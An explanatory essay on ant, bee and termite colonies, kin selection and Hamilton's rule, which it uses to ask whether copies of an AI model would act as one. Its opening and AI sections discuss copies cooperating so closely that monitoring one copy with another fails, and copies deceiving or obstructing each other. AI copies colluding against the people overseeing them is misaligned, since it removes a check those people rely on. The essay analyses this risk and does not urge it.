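# Eusocial insects and kin selection as analogies for coordinated AI copies

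## The comparison and the terms it needs

An AI model is software that a company trains once and can then run in many copies at the same time. Social insects are the closest natural test of whether it is reasonable to expect those copies to act as one. An ant colony or a beehive holds thousands of separate animals that feed, build and fight as though they had a single purpose. Biologists have spent more than a century studying how united these colonies really are and what produces that unity.

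In a 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related programs whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, and he compared such groups with insect colonies. His paper of the same year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, develops the idea for software copies of human minds. Whether copies would cooperate like a colony affects how dangerous a large population of AI systems would be. If copies have separate purposes, one may refuse to go along with another or report it, which warns the people in charge. Setting some copies to watch the others is a much weaker safeguard if they all cooperate the way a colony seems to.

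### How ants, honeybees and termites live

Biologists call these insects eusocial, a word Suzanne Batra introduced in 1966 in her work on bees. Eusocial animals live in groups where generations overlap, adults help care for young that are not their own, and some members breed while others breed little or not at all. Some biologists reserve the word for species with a permanently sterile class of helpers. The wider sense is more useful for a comparison with AI because it includes the many species whose workers can still lay eggs, in which the colony's unity is an open question. All ants and termites are eusocial, as are some bees and wasps, a few aphids, thrips, beetles and shrimps, and two kinds of mole-rat.

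A caste is a set of colony members with a common role and, in many species, a body suited to it. The queen is the female who lays the eggs. Workers do nearly everything else, and some species also have soldiers with outsized heads or jaws. A female larva's diet usually determines her caste. *Epigenetics as an answer to Darwin's "special difficulty"* (Herb, 2014) describes how different feeding leads larvae to develop into queens or workers, with chemical marks on the DNA helping to form the two types. A queen and a worker from the same nest may therefore be sisters who differ mainly in what they ate as larvae.

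An ant colony usually starts with one female, as the entomologist William Morton Wheeler described in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911). A young queen mates, finds a site, drops her wings and seals herself in a small cavity in soil or wood. She lays a few eggs and feeds the larvae on her saliva, living off her body fat and the flight muscles she no longer needs. The first workers are few and stunted, but they dig their way out, bring food back to the queen and take over the care of her brood. After that she does little except eat and lay eggs, for ten to thirteen years by Wheeler's figures. Later workers are bigger, and soldiers appear in the species that have them. The colony rears males and virgin queens only after this, and those queens can found colonies of their own. A colony may last thirty or forty years, though few of its workers live beyond three or four, and it usually dwindles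 away if the queen dies and no fertile daughter replaces her. In some species, a mature colony may keep several mated queens, in extreme cases forty or fifty, and spread by sending a queen with a party of workers to settle nearby.

*Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes how honeybee colonies multiply by splitting. The workers rear several new queens in extra-large cells on special food, and the old queen leaves with much of the workforce to start a new colony. The first new queen to emerge then finds the others in their cells and stings them to death. The queens she kills are her half-sisters, because a honeybee queen mates with several males.

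Neither kind of queen gives orders. Wheeler thought the title "not altogether inapt" only because human queens do not necessarily govern either. Strassmann and Queller explain how honeybees share out the work of foraging when no bee knows the state of the whole hive:

- A forager who has found nectar dances to recruit others, and she dances more intensely the better her source. More bees follow her, so the colony's effort shifts towards the richer flowers.
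- When the hive is short of nectar, the bees that process it crowd close to the entrance and unload her quickly. The quick unloading prompts her to dance harder, and more foragers go out.
- When nectar comes in faster than the processors can handle, she has a long wait. She then performs a different dance, which brings other workers over to processing.

Each bee responds to a local cue, such as how long it has to wait, and the adjustment makes sense only at the scale of the hive. Behaviour like this leads people to speak of a colony as one creature.

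Termites evolved a similar colony life separately. A king stays in the nest with the queen, the workers are of both sexes, and every termite has two parents and inherits half its genes from each, as humans do. In ants, bees and wasps, only females work, and males hatch from unfertilised eggs and so have no father, a system called haplodiploidy. Reserve breeders can replace a termite king or queen that dies, whereas an ant worker that takes over the laying cannot fully replace a queen, because she has not mated. Termites show that colony life does not depend on the unusual genetics of ants and bees, so it would be a mistake to begin the comparison with AI by looking for a counterpart to those genetics in software.

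### From Darwin's difficulty to Hamilton's answer

Natural selection preserves traits that help their owners leave offspring, but sterile worker insects leave none. Charles Darwin wrote in *Origin of Species* that these insects had at first seemed to him "actually fatal to my whole theory", a phrase that Darwin Online's comparison of editions traces to the first edition of 1859.

Darwin thought selection could explain sterility itself. Insects occasionally turn up sterile in nature, and if a community profited from having some members who worked but did not breed, selection could make that regular. He found it much harder to explain how workers had come to differ so much from their parents. A worker ant may lack wings or even eyes, and her instincts differ from her mother's, yet she cannot pass any improvement on to a daughter. It was harder still to explain why the workers of some species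 differ from each other. To illustrate the differences among West African driver ants, Darwin asked his readers to imagine a group of builders, many five feet four inches tall and many sixteen feet tall. The larger men's heads would be four times as big as the smaller men's, rather than three times as big in proportion to their height, and their jaws nearly five times as big.

Darwin's solution was that selection "may be applied to the family, as well as to the individual". A cattle breeder who likes the marbling in a slaughtered ox cannot breed from the ox, but he can breed from the same stock to get more like it. In the same way, fertile ants whose sterile offspring served the community well would flourish and pass on the tendency to produce such offspring. Darwin predicted that if castes had formed gradually, some nests should contain workers of intermediate build, and he found them in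 driver ants, among others. His confidence seems to have grown, since the conclusion opened with "Thus I believe" in every edition up to 1869 and with "Hence we may conclude" in 1872, according to Darwin Online. He still could not say how closely related a family had to be for this to work, or why its members should not compete with one another.

Wheeler argued from the colony's anatomy that it is an organism, which he defined as a coordinated system of activities directed at getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself and them. An ant colony does all of this. It also keeps its identity over time and resists merging with neighbouring colonies. Its queen corresponds to a fertilised egg. Together with the young males and virgin queens, she also corresponds to an animal's reproductive cells, while the workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. The colony can also heal.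 If an experimenter removes every worker from a young colony, a queen with enough fat in reserve will rear a new set. Wheeler meant all this literally and called the colony "a true organism". *Revising the Superorganism* (2019) recounts that he later called it a "superorganism". Biologists now use that word for a colony whose members are so specialised and interdependent that it makes sense to study the whole as one organism.

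The likeness between an insect colony and an organism has limits even in anatomy. Strassmann and Queller point out that colonies almost never have five or more castes, while many small multicellular organisms have ten or more types of cell. They suggest that colony members have less need to specialise because they can walk about.

A deeper problem is that some of Wheeler's evidence supports two readings. He noted that when an ant colony loses its queen, a worker often develops her ovaries and begins to lay eggs, and he counted this as the colony imperfectly regrowing a lost part. But a worker's unfertilised eggs develop into males, and a worker with sons is passing on her own genes. She could be repairing the colony or serving her own interest, and we can't tell which from even a good description of how the colony functions.

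William Hamilton, a British biologist, supplied the missing reasoning in two papers of 1964 by following the gene instead of the individual. A gene can reach the next generation through its bearer's own young or through the young of relatives who carry copies of it. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (2018) applies this to workers: a gene that causes them to share food or defend the nest can spread if their sacrifice saves enough siblings who probably carry it too. Hamilton expressed the condition as a rule that weighs the helper's loss against the relatives' gain, with the gain counting for less the more distant the relatives are. Strassmann and Queller point out that without any relatedness, selection would not favour giving up one's own reproduction, however large the benefit to others. The same reasoning predicts conflict, because the interests of relatives who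 share only some of their genes overlap only partly. A family of insects should therefore cooperate a great deal but still conflict over some things.

Biologists have not fully settled how well kin selection explains eusociality. Herbers (2009), in *Darwin's 'one special difficulty'*, judged Hamilton's rule robust and fertile but called his explanation of eusociality contentious. The following year, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson argued that it would be better to calculate the average reproductive success of all individuals that carry a gene. The evolutionary biologist Michael Doebeli recalls the fierce debate that followed. This dispute matters less to the comparison with AI than it might seem.

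The dispute concerns the method of calculation and how eusociality first arose. It does not challenge the observation that colonies are families. Strassmann and Queller report substantial relatedness in all but a few species, and those few descended recently from species with higher relatedness.

### What an AI copy is

The weights of a model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. They change during training but not during ordinary use. An AI copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model have the same weights. They differ in context, meaning the instructions, messages, documents and results of earlier steps that each copy works from. One copy may be reading a contract while another is halfway through writing a computer program, and nothing in the first copy's context reaches the second unless a person or software passes it on. Two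 copies can give different answers even to the same question, because most systems choose their words partly at random.

This is a little like the queen and the worker, who differ mainly in what they ate. A closer parallel is Darwin's observation that however long sterile worker ants kept up a habit, it could not affect the fertile males and females, who alone leave descendants. He used this against Lamarck's doctrine that animals inherit their parents' habits. In much the same way, a copy's experience during a task does not change the model's weights. Whatever it works out is lost when the run ends, unless someone saves it as text for later copies or the company uses the record to train the model further.

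The likeness stops at reproduction. Many worker ants have working ovaries, and every worker has relatives whose young carry some of her genes. A worker can therefore gain or lose descendants by what she does, and Hamilton's reasoning is about that possibility. An AI copy in ordinary use has no offspring to gain or lose. A person or a program starts and stops it, and any copies it starts itself run on the same weights as all the others and inherit no variation from it.

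### What counts as acting as one

AI copies can behave alike without cooperating, as when a thousand of them make the same arithmetic mistake. Physical attachment is not a reliable sign of unified action either, since ants are no more joined together than birds in a flock. *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies* (2016) notes that recent authors look instead at whether members' reproductive interests coincide, whether selection still operates within the group, and how much cooperation and conflict there is. Three similar measures make it possible to test whether a particular group's action is unified.

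Eusocial species differ in how much colony members still reproduce for themselves. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, the workers lay eggs that become males, while in others they have partly or entirely stopped. The less workers reproduce, the more they depend on the colony's success to pass on their genes.

Biologists can also measure what a colony loses to internal conflict. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, a female larva can apparently determine her own caste. Strassmann and Queller report that 5–20% of females become queens, although a colony only occasionally needs a new one. The workers kill the surplus queens, so the colony wastes the effort of raising up to a fifth of its females.

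The last is whether members sacrifice themselves for the group. A honeybee dies after stinging because her barbed sting tears out of her body. The sting stays in the victim and keeps pumping venom, which makes the hive safer.

These measures do not apply equally well to AI. Copies score zero on reproducing for themselves, but they would do so whether or not they cooperated, so the score is not evidence of unity. Internal conflict transfers easily, as the effort wasted when copies obstruct or deceive one another or undo one another's work. Self-sacrifice is harder to apply. A copy that accepts deletion, or abandons its own task so that the others can finish theirs, resembles a honeybee that dies after stinging, but it has given something up only if it would otherwise have acted to keep running or to complete that task.

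## How relatedness is counted, and what Hamilton's rule predicts

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and c is the number the helper loses.

### Following one gene variant

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the rule by tracking how common a gene variant is from one generation to the next. Take a variant that makes its bearers more helpful. Give each animal a score, p, for the share of its copies of that gene that are the helpful variant, so that an animal with two sets of genes scores 0, 1/2 or 1. Let q be the score of the animal it interacts with. An animal's number of offspring, w, is then

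w = w₀ − cp + bq + e

where w₀ is the number it would have if neither animal carried the variant, and e covers everything else, including luck. Being helpful costs c, and having a helpful partner brings in b.

The derivation also needs an equation that George Price published in 1970. It links the change in the average score to the covariance of w and p, which is positive when animals with high scores tend to have more offspring. Leaving out mutation, and assuming that parents pass on all their gene copies with equal chances,

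(average w) × (change in average p) = Cov(w, p)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

(average w) × (change in average p) = (rb − c) × Var(p), where r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

The variance, Var(p), measures how much the scores differ across the population. It is positive whenever they differ at all, so the helpful variant spreads exactly when rb > c.

The formula for r gives the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best predicts the partner's score from the animal's own. If an animal's score is above the population average by some amount, its partner's score will typically be above average by r times that amount. Suppose the helpful variant makes up 10% of the gene copies in a population and an animal has only that variant. A partner with r = 1/2 has an expected score of 55%, halfway between the average and 100%. If the variant makes up 90% of the copies instead,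 the partner's expected score is 95%, again halfway. A stranger's expected score equals the population average, 10% in the first population and 90% in the second, so r is zero in both.

Relatedness measures genetic similarity relative to the population average, not the percentage of DNA that two animals share. Two unrelated bees of the same species share nearly all their DNA, but their relatedness is zero. If help reaches carriers and non-carriers of a variant in proportion to their numbers, it does not change how common the variant is, however similar the animals are. If every animal in the population carries the variant, relatedness at that gene is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by a variance of zero, and there is no variation for selection to act on.

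r is usually positive because of family ties, but they don't appear in the formula. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* counts any non-random genetic association towards r, including one produced by a "greenbeard" gene, which makes its bearers recognisable and inclined to help one another. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the regression form of the rule covers every case of natural selection, even those where r is zero, and that a rule this abstract leaves room for doubt about what it explains.

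### Relatedness within a colony

In a large population without inbreeding, the family tree is enough to work out r between relatives. In such a population, r is the probability that a given relative has inherited the same gene copy as one picked at random from a worker.

In ants, bees and wasps, a male has a single set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, and every full sister shares all of those. The other half come from her mother, and a full sister has an even chance of sharing each one. Relatedness between full sisters is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A brother has no father, so he shares none of the worker's paternal genes and has an even chance of sharing each maternal one. Her relatedness to him is therefore 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

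| Relative | r |
|---|---|
| Full sister (ants, bees, wasps) | 3/4 |
| Half-sister with a different father | 1/4 |
| Brother | 1/4 |
| Own son or daughter | 1/2 |
| Full sister's son | 3/8 |
| Full sibling in termites | 1/2 |
| Member of the same clone | 1 |

The figures for males are half what the regression alone gives. All of a son's genes come from his mother, so his score follows hers twice as closely as a daughter's does, and the regression gives 1 for a son and 1/2 for a brother. Biologists usually halve these values because, in the simplest case, a male contributes half as much as a female to the genes of later generations, since he has one set of genes and fathers only daughters.

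The value of 3/4 depends on the queen having mated with one male. If she mates with k males who father equal shares of her daughters, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, and their average relatedness is

(1/k) × 3/4 + (1 − 1/k) × 1/4 = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

A worker's average relatedness to her sisters is 0.75 if the queen has one mate, 0.5 if she has two and 0.30 if she has ten. Her relatedness to her brothers is always 0.25, because the queen's sons inherit no genes from her mates. A worker is therefore more closely related to a sister's son than to a brother when the queen has one mate, but less closely related when the queen has more than two. This reversal matters when workers destroy each other's eggs.

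Suppose a worker can either lay eggs and add four sons to the next generation, or feed the queen's larvae and add three young queens. Weighted by relatedness, the four sons are worth 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the queen mated once, the young queens are the worker's full sisters and are worth 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, so helping is better. If the queen mated with ten males, they are worth only 3 × 0.30 = 0.9, so laying is better, and the worker would have to add at least seven young queens for helping to be better. The sum includes only young that will themselves breed, and extra workers matter through the breeders they later rear.

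A gene variant that makes workers more likely to help spreads when Hamilton's rule is satisfied and declines when it isn't, without any ant doing the calculation. An individual's inclusive fitness is the sum of its effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness.

In a clone, a worker has a relatedness of 1 to both her own daughters and her sisters, so selection favours whichever course of action produces more young. The same is true for a termite, which has a relatedness of 1/2 to both its siblings and its offspring.

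### Why three-quarters does not explain the ants

Hamilton noticed that a female ant, bee or wasp is more closely related to her full sisters than to her own young. Other things being equal, she would pass on more of her genes by staying at home to raise sisters than by having young of her own. This seemed to explain why eusociality had evolved many times in the Hymenoptera, the insect order that includes ants, bees and wasps, but rarely elsewhere, and why only females work in those colonies. The idea became standard in textbooks, as Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson recall in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010).

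A worker's low relatedness to her brothers offsets her high relatedness to her sisters. If she helps her mother raise equal numbers of sons and daughters, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. She could do better by raising mostly sisters, but Strassmann and Queller explain that this advantage disappears once the population's sex ratio settles. As females come to outnumber males, each male has more mates on average and leaves more offspring, so raising a brother becomes more worthwhile.

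The distribution of social species also did not fit the haplodiploidy hypothesis. Termites had always been an exception, and biologists went on to find eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole-rats whose males have two parents. The statistical association between haplodiploidy and eusociality disappeared. Nowak and colleagues also note that about 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives are haplodiploid but none is eusocial, nor are any of the 4,000 known sawflies and horntails. A simpler explanation for the all-female workforce of ants, bees and wasps is that in solitary wasps and bees the mother already builds the nest, finds food for the young and guards them with her sting, so daughters inherit the abilities a worker needs.

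Hamilton's rule does not depend on this hypothesis. Selection can favour helping even when siblings are no more closely related to the helper than offspring, as long as b is large enough. Strassmann and Queller describe two ways this can happen. In "fortress defence", the family lives inside its food supply, as termites do in wood, and a daughter who stays avoids the risk of dying on the way to a new site. In "life insurance", the young need feeding for a long time, and they die if a lone mother is killed while foraging. Suppose each adult has an even chance of surviving until the young are grown. A lone mother's brood then survives half the time, but with two adults, at least one lives to finish raising the brood three times out of four.

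### Lifetime monogamy

Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, hypothesised that sterile castes arose only in families where both parents stayed with one partner for life. The average relatedness to siblings in such a family is 1/2, the same as to offspring, so relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule and leaves b > c. Even a small gain in productivity from helping at the mother's nest is then enough to favour helping, provided the gain lasts through the helpers' lives. An ant queen who mates once and stores the sperm meets the condition of lifetime monogamy even though her mate is long dead.

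When a queen mates with more than one male, her daughters are less related to their siblings, on average, than to their own offspring. With k mates, average relatedness to brothers and sisters is 1/4 + 1/(4k) in both termites and ants. With two mates it is 3/8, so a helper has to add a third more siblings than the offspring she gives up. With ten mates she has to add about 80% more.

Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested whether females in the first eusocial species mated with only one male. Relatedness is quite low in some of today's social insects, and Edward Wilson had proposed that close kinship was a by-product of colony life and played no part in starting it. If he was right, the first eusocial females need not have mated only once. The team collected mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps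 and ants, covering eight of the nine separate origins of eusociality in the Hymenoptera. They placed the records on the evolutionary tree and inferred the most likely mating habit of each lineage's ancestor.

Single mating was the most likely ancestral state in all eight lineages. The probability that it was not ancestral ranged from below 0.0001 for a lineage of sphecid wasps, which has only one eusocial species, to 0.034 for ants and 0.043 for the group that includes paper wasps and hornets. In most living species, females still mate once. In about a quarter, some females mate more often, but the species average is below two effective mates, a count that adjusts for males fathering unequal shares of the offspring. Higher averages occur in nine groups, such as the honeybees, and always evolved later.

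The study also examined whether workers could still mate and take over as the main breeder. Workers could not do so in any species whose queens had more than two effective mates. In the lineages where some workers have lost this ability, they lost it before or at about the same time as queens began mating with multiple males. This is what we would expect from kin selection (selection through effects on relatives). A daughter has less reason to stay when her siblings are half-siblings, but she can act on that only if she is still able to leave and breed.

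Hughes and colleagues could not tell whether single mating came before eusociality or arose along with it, a weakness in the reconstruction that they partly acknowledge. In *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, Olejarz and colleagues argue that if most ancestral species in the Hymenoptera mated once anyway, it is no surprise that the ancestors of the social ones did too. The same method would show that all eight lineages began with haplodiploidy, and few people still think haplodiploidy made them social. In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson similarly complained that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial. The objection is fair against the first result but has less force against the second, which compares eusocial species with one another, though Wilson thought multiple mating had other explanations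 there as well.

Single mating may not always make helping easier to evolve. In simulations by Nonacs (*Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated several times. Siblings were then less closely related, but a brood with several fathers was more likely to contain at least one helper.

Olejarz and colleagues found cases in which a gene for worker sterility could spread only if queens mated twice. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* traces this result to the assumption that a recessive variant sterilises every worker with two copies. When rare, such a variant sterilises half the workers in a singly mated queen's colony and a quarter in a doubly mated queen's, so double mating favours its spread if colonies do best with a quarter of their workers sterile. If a variant instead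 sterilises only some of the workers with two copies, a singly mated queen's colony can also have a quarter sterile. The cases favouring double mating then disappear, as long as a worker's sterility does not harm her nestmates' reproduction.

*Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility* treats the sterility of existing workers and the first appearance of a worker caste as separate questions. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* addresses the second by combining a model with measurements from the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. Eusociality could begin with two or even three mates if colonies grew fast enough, but only with one at the growth rate measured in the wasp. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) similarly objects that another model with multiple mating describes situations that have not occurred in nature.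 Single mating seems to be the condition under which ordinary gains from helping were enough, rather than a logical requirement.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wanted to do without relatedness as an explanation. Their attack was more striking because Wilson had once been among the main proponents of Hamilton's theory, as Woodford (2019) notes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*. They objected that inclusive fitness adds up the separate effects of individual acts, when effects often don't combine by addition. For example, one ant working alone makes no progress on a task that needs three. They argued that the method also requires weak selection and special kinds of population structure, and that where it works, it gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation of how gene variants spread. Models of cooperation often produce a condition of the form "something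 > c/b", but the three claimed that the "something" is usually not relatedness.

Nowak and colleagues offered their own model. In it, a solitary female feeds her larvae in a nest, and daughters with two copies of a recessive mutation are likely to stay instead of leaving. A queen whose daughters stay lays more eggs and is less likely to die. The mutation can spread only if these benefits are large and begin while the colony is still small, but it is hard to dislodge once it is common. Nowak and colleagues concluded that a defensible nest near food causes eusociality, and that relatedness is a consequence of it. They argued that selection acts on the queen and that workers are in effect extensions of her, not independent agents, because what workers do depends on the genes of the queen and of the sperm she has stored.

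In *Inclusive fitness return to the wrestling ring*, Zimmer quotes one critic as saying that the paper "shows the shortcomings of the authors". Abbot, Abe, Alcock and 134 colleagues replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011) that the paper was based on a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence. Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues stated their counterclaim in the title of a second reply, *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality* (2011).

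Strassmann and Queller described a comparison of wasp and bee species in which some workers begin to lay eggs when their colony loses its queen. Laying workers made up at most 40% of the workforce in any species, and there were fewer of them where workers were more closely related. Relatedness explained 62% of the variation between species in the share of workers that kept helping. Nowak and colleagues did not accept such correlations as tests. They wanted someone to measure every quantity in the inclusive fitness formula for a particular case, and said nobody had. That is a reasonable standard for testing the full theory, but a correlation this strong is awkward for the view that relatedness is merely a by-product, because these colonies were all social already and still differed in the way Hamilton's rule predicts.

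The 2010 model has held up less well than the general complaint. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, explored a wider range of models of the same type and found that relatedness had a causal effect and that it made sense to treat workers as agents. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that the new models described hypothetical situations irrelevant to how eusociality evolved. Even so, the disagreement had narrowed. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, interpreted the other side as saying that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become social. They agreed with this, since it follows directly from rb > c.

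The remaining dispute is largely about what b and c mean, which is why one side can say that Hamilton's rule almost never holds and the other that it always does. If b and c are the effects of an act, fixed in advance, the rule can fail when effects combine in complicated ways. If they are whatever numbers best fit a straight line to the offspring counts, the rule is always correct. But as Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, it then predicts nothing, because the change in the population has to be known before anyone can fit the line.

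Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a way out. A straight line is only one of many models that could link genes to offspring, and each model produces its own version of the rule. All of these versions get the direction of selection right, so being right in general is no reason to prefer the classical one. A biologist should choose the version whose terms match how the animals really affect one another. Suppose that a helpful partner brings a benefit b, and that there is a further benefit d only if both animals help. The condition for helping to spread becomes

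rb + [r + (1 − r)m]d > c

where m is the average score in the population. Take r = 1/2, b = 1, d = 0.8 and c = 1. When the helpful variant makes up 10% of gene copies, the left side is 0.94 and helping declines. At 90% it is 1.26 and helping spreads. Someone who insisted on the classical rule could still get the direction right each time, but only with values of b and c that changed as the variant became commoner. Between strangers r is zero and the condition shrinks to md > c, so helping can persist without any relatedness once enough others do it. It has then stopped being a sacrifice for most of those who help.

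Van Veelen therefore argues that biologists should find out what form the effects take instead of asking whether Hamilton's rule holds. Allen welcomes the approach but notes that it shares the old method's limitation, since both describe a change whose outcome is already known.

Defenders of the original theory have also faced a different challenge, from biologists who want to count the help an animal receives as well as the help it gives. The new total is called "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose a young animal helps its parents and later has helpers of its own when it breeds. The extra young it raises with their help are already counted in the helpers' inclusive fitness, and counting them for the first animal as well makes helping look more beneficial than it is.

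## What members of a colony still compete over

Biologists can use Hamilton's rule to predict what colony members should disagree about and which side each should take. They have tested these predictions about how many males a colony rears, which larvae become queens, and who replaces a breeder. Workers and queens also compete to lay the eggs that become males, and this affects the other conflicts. When biologists say that a worker "prefers" an outcome, they mean that selection favours genes that lead workers to bring it about.

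### Sisters or brothers

A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. A worker whose mother mated once is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers. In 1976, Robert Trivers and Hope Hare worked out how this difference should affect the way a colony divides its resources between young queens and males.

The answer depends on what other colonies are doing, because the rarer sex gets more matings per head. Suppose the whole population spends a share x of its resources on young queens and the rest on males. If each queen mates once, a unit of food spent on queens earns matings in proportion to 1/x, and a unit spent on males earns them in proportion to 1/(1 − x). A worker does equally well from both when

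(3/4) / x = (1/4) / (1 − x)

This gives x = 3/4, so workers should prefer to give sisters three times as much food as brothers. At that ratio, the same amount of food yields three times as many matings when given to a brother as when given to a sister, which cancels out the workers' higher relatedness to sisters. The queen is related to her sons and daughters equally, by 1/2, so she does best when x = 1/2. If the population puts 60% of its food into young queens, workers gain by raising that share and queens gain by lowering it.

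Trivers and Hare found that ant species likely to have a single, once-mated queen invested in females and males at a ratio closer to 3:1 than to 1:1. Bumblebees do not fit this pattern. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* reports that the median share of investment in queens was only 0.32 across 11 populations of seven bumblebee species. Relatedness alone therefore does not determine a population's ratio.

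Comparing colonies within one population is a better test, because they face the same supply of mates. Suppose the population puts 70% of its investment into young queens and 30% into males. For workers whose mother mated once, a unit invested in sisters is worth 0.75/0.7 = 1.07 and a unit invested in brothers 0.25/0.3 = 0.83, so they should rear only sisters. If the mother mated equally with two males, relatedness to sisters falls to 0.5, which lowers the value of a unit invested in them to 0.71. Brothers are still worth 0.83, so these workers should rear only brothers. The theory therefore predicts that colonies will specialise according to how many males their queen mated with.

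Liselotte Sundström and colleagues confirmed this in the ant *Formica exsecta* in 1996, and Strassmann and Queller report that researchers have since found the same pattern in many other species. The *Formica* queens laid the same proportion of male eggs whether they had mated once or several times. Workers in the colonies with once-mated queens then killed many of the male larvae. The colony lost whatever resources it had already put into those larvae, which would not have happened if the queen and workers had favored the same sex ratio.

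The queen controls which eggs she fertilises, but the workers control which larvae survive. In some species, the workers also influence how many female larvae develop into queens. *A heritable component in sex ratio and caste determination* notes that in other species the outcome is a compromise between the queen and the workers. A meta-analysis described in *Conflict resolution and evolution of social structures in insect societies* found that workers generally have a large influence on the colony's sex ratio.

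### Which larvae become queens

A female larva is more closely related to her own offspring (1/2) than to a full sister's (3/8), so she would do better as a queen than as a worker helping a sister who became queen. Adult workers have no such stake in which larva becomes a queen. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001) point out in *Inclusive fitness theory* that when the queen has mated once, the adults gain simply from rearing the right number of queens.

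In most species, the adults control which larvae become queens, because a queen is larger than a worker and needs more food. *Melipona* stingless bees are the exception. Their queens are no bigger than workers, and each larva grows up in a sealed cell that already holds enough food to make either. The adults therefore can't stop a larva from becoming a queen, and colonies produce far more queens than they need.

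Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen (2003), in *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera*, analysed how many larvae should do this. Let g be the share of female larvae that become queens, R_f a larva's relatedness to her sisters, and R_m her relatedness to the males the colony rears, weighted by how much males contribute to later generations. The calculation considers a larva that becomes slightly more likely to develop into a queen:

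- Her own chance of heading a new colony rises in proportion to 1/g.
- She takes that chance from other young queens, who are her sisters, which costs her R_f/g.
- The colony has fewer workers. If its output falls in proportion, it produces fewer swarms and fewer males, which costs her (R_f + R_m)/(1 − g).

The gain and the losses balance when (1 − R_f)/g = (R_f + R_m)/(1 − g), which simplifies to

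g = (1 − R_f)/(1 + R_m)

If the queen mated once and lays all the male eggs, R_f is 3/4 and R_m is 1/4, so the predicted share is (1/4)/(5/4), or 20%. If workers lay all the male eggs, the males are nephews and R_m is 3/4, so the share is (1/4)/(7/4), or about 14%. The usual figure of 3/8 for a sister's son includes the halving for males. That halving does not apply here because a male whose worker daughters lay the male eggs passes on genes through those males as well as through young queens.

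In a clone, R_f is 1 and the predicted share is zero, whatever the value of R_m, because a larva gains nothing by taking the place of a genetically identical sister. The model leaves out the few queens a colony needs, so a share of zero means that no surplus queens are expected. The model is about larvae competing to reproduce, so it doesn't by itself show that identical AI copies would be in harmony.

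Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, compared the predictions with counts from nature.

| Colony | R_f | R_m | Predicted share of queens | Counted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Melipona beecheii*, queen lays all males | 3/4 | 1/4 | 20% | 15.8% |
| *Melipona favosa*, workers lay nearly all males | 3/4 | about 3/4 | about 14% | 5.1% |
| Honeybee, if larvae could choose | about 0.30 | 1/4 | 56% | about 0.02% |
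| Clone | 1 | any | 0% | none given |

Two other *Melipona* species, in which workers lay roughly a third to a half of the males, fell in between, at 7.1% and 8.6%. Fewer larvae became queens where the harm fell on closer relatives, as the theory predicts. But the trend covers only four species, and all the counts were below the predicted levels. Some earlier counts, of 21–22%, had seemed to match the predicted 20% almost exactly.

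Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, traced the gap to the old model's assumption that losing 10% of new workers reduces a colony's output by 10%. About 2.5% of *Melipona* workers die each day, so many new workers only replace the dead. On the study's average figures, a colony in which 10% of female larvae become queens grows about 22% more slowly than one with no surplus queens, and at about 45% it stops growing. Becoming a queen therefore harms relatives more than the old model assumed. For eight species, the revised model predicts that an average of 10% of female larvae become queens, compared with 18.5% in the old model and 8.4% observed. The observed average across 21 species is 9.7%.

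The prediction has a wide margin, from about 5% to 13%, and the team knew about the mismatch before building the model. Even so, the team took the model's colony growth figures from separate measurements and did not adjust them to fit the queen counts. The evidence for differences between species has weakened. The newer figures are 11.2% for *M. beecheii* and 7.8% for *M. favosa*, with overlapping margins of error, and Ferreira and colleagues considered the data too uncertain to analyse species individually.

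The alternative explanation that surplus queens are a reserve in case the old queen dies seems weak, because other stingless bees and honeybees face the same risk, yet only about 0.07% of their female larvae become queens. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* tested in *M. beecheii* whether adult workers cause the surplus with a chemical, geraniol, and benefit when the extra queens take over unrelated colonies. It found neither an effect of geraniol nor any such takeovers.

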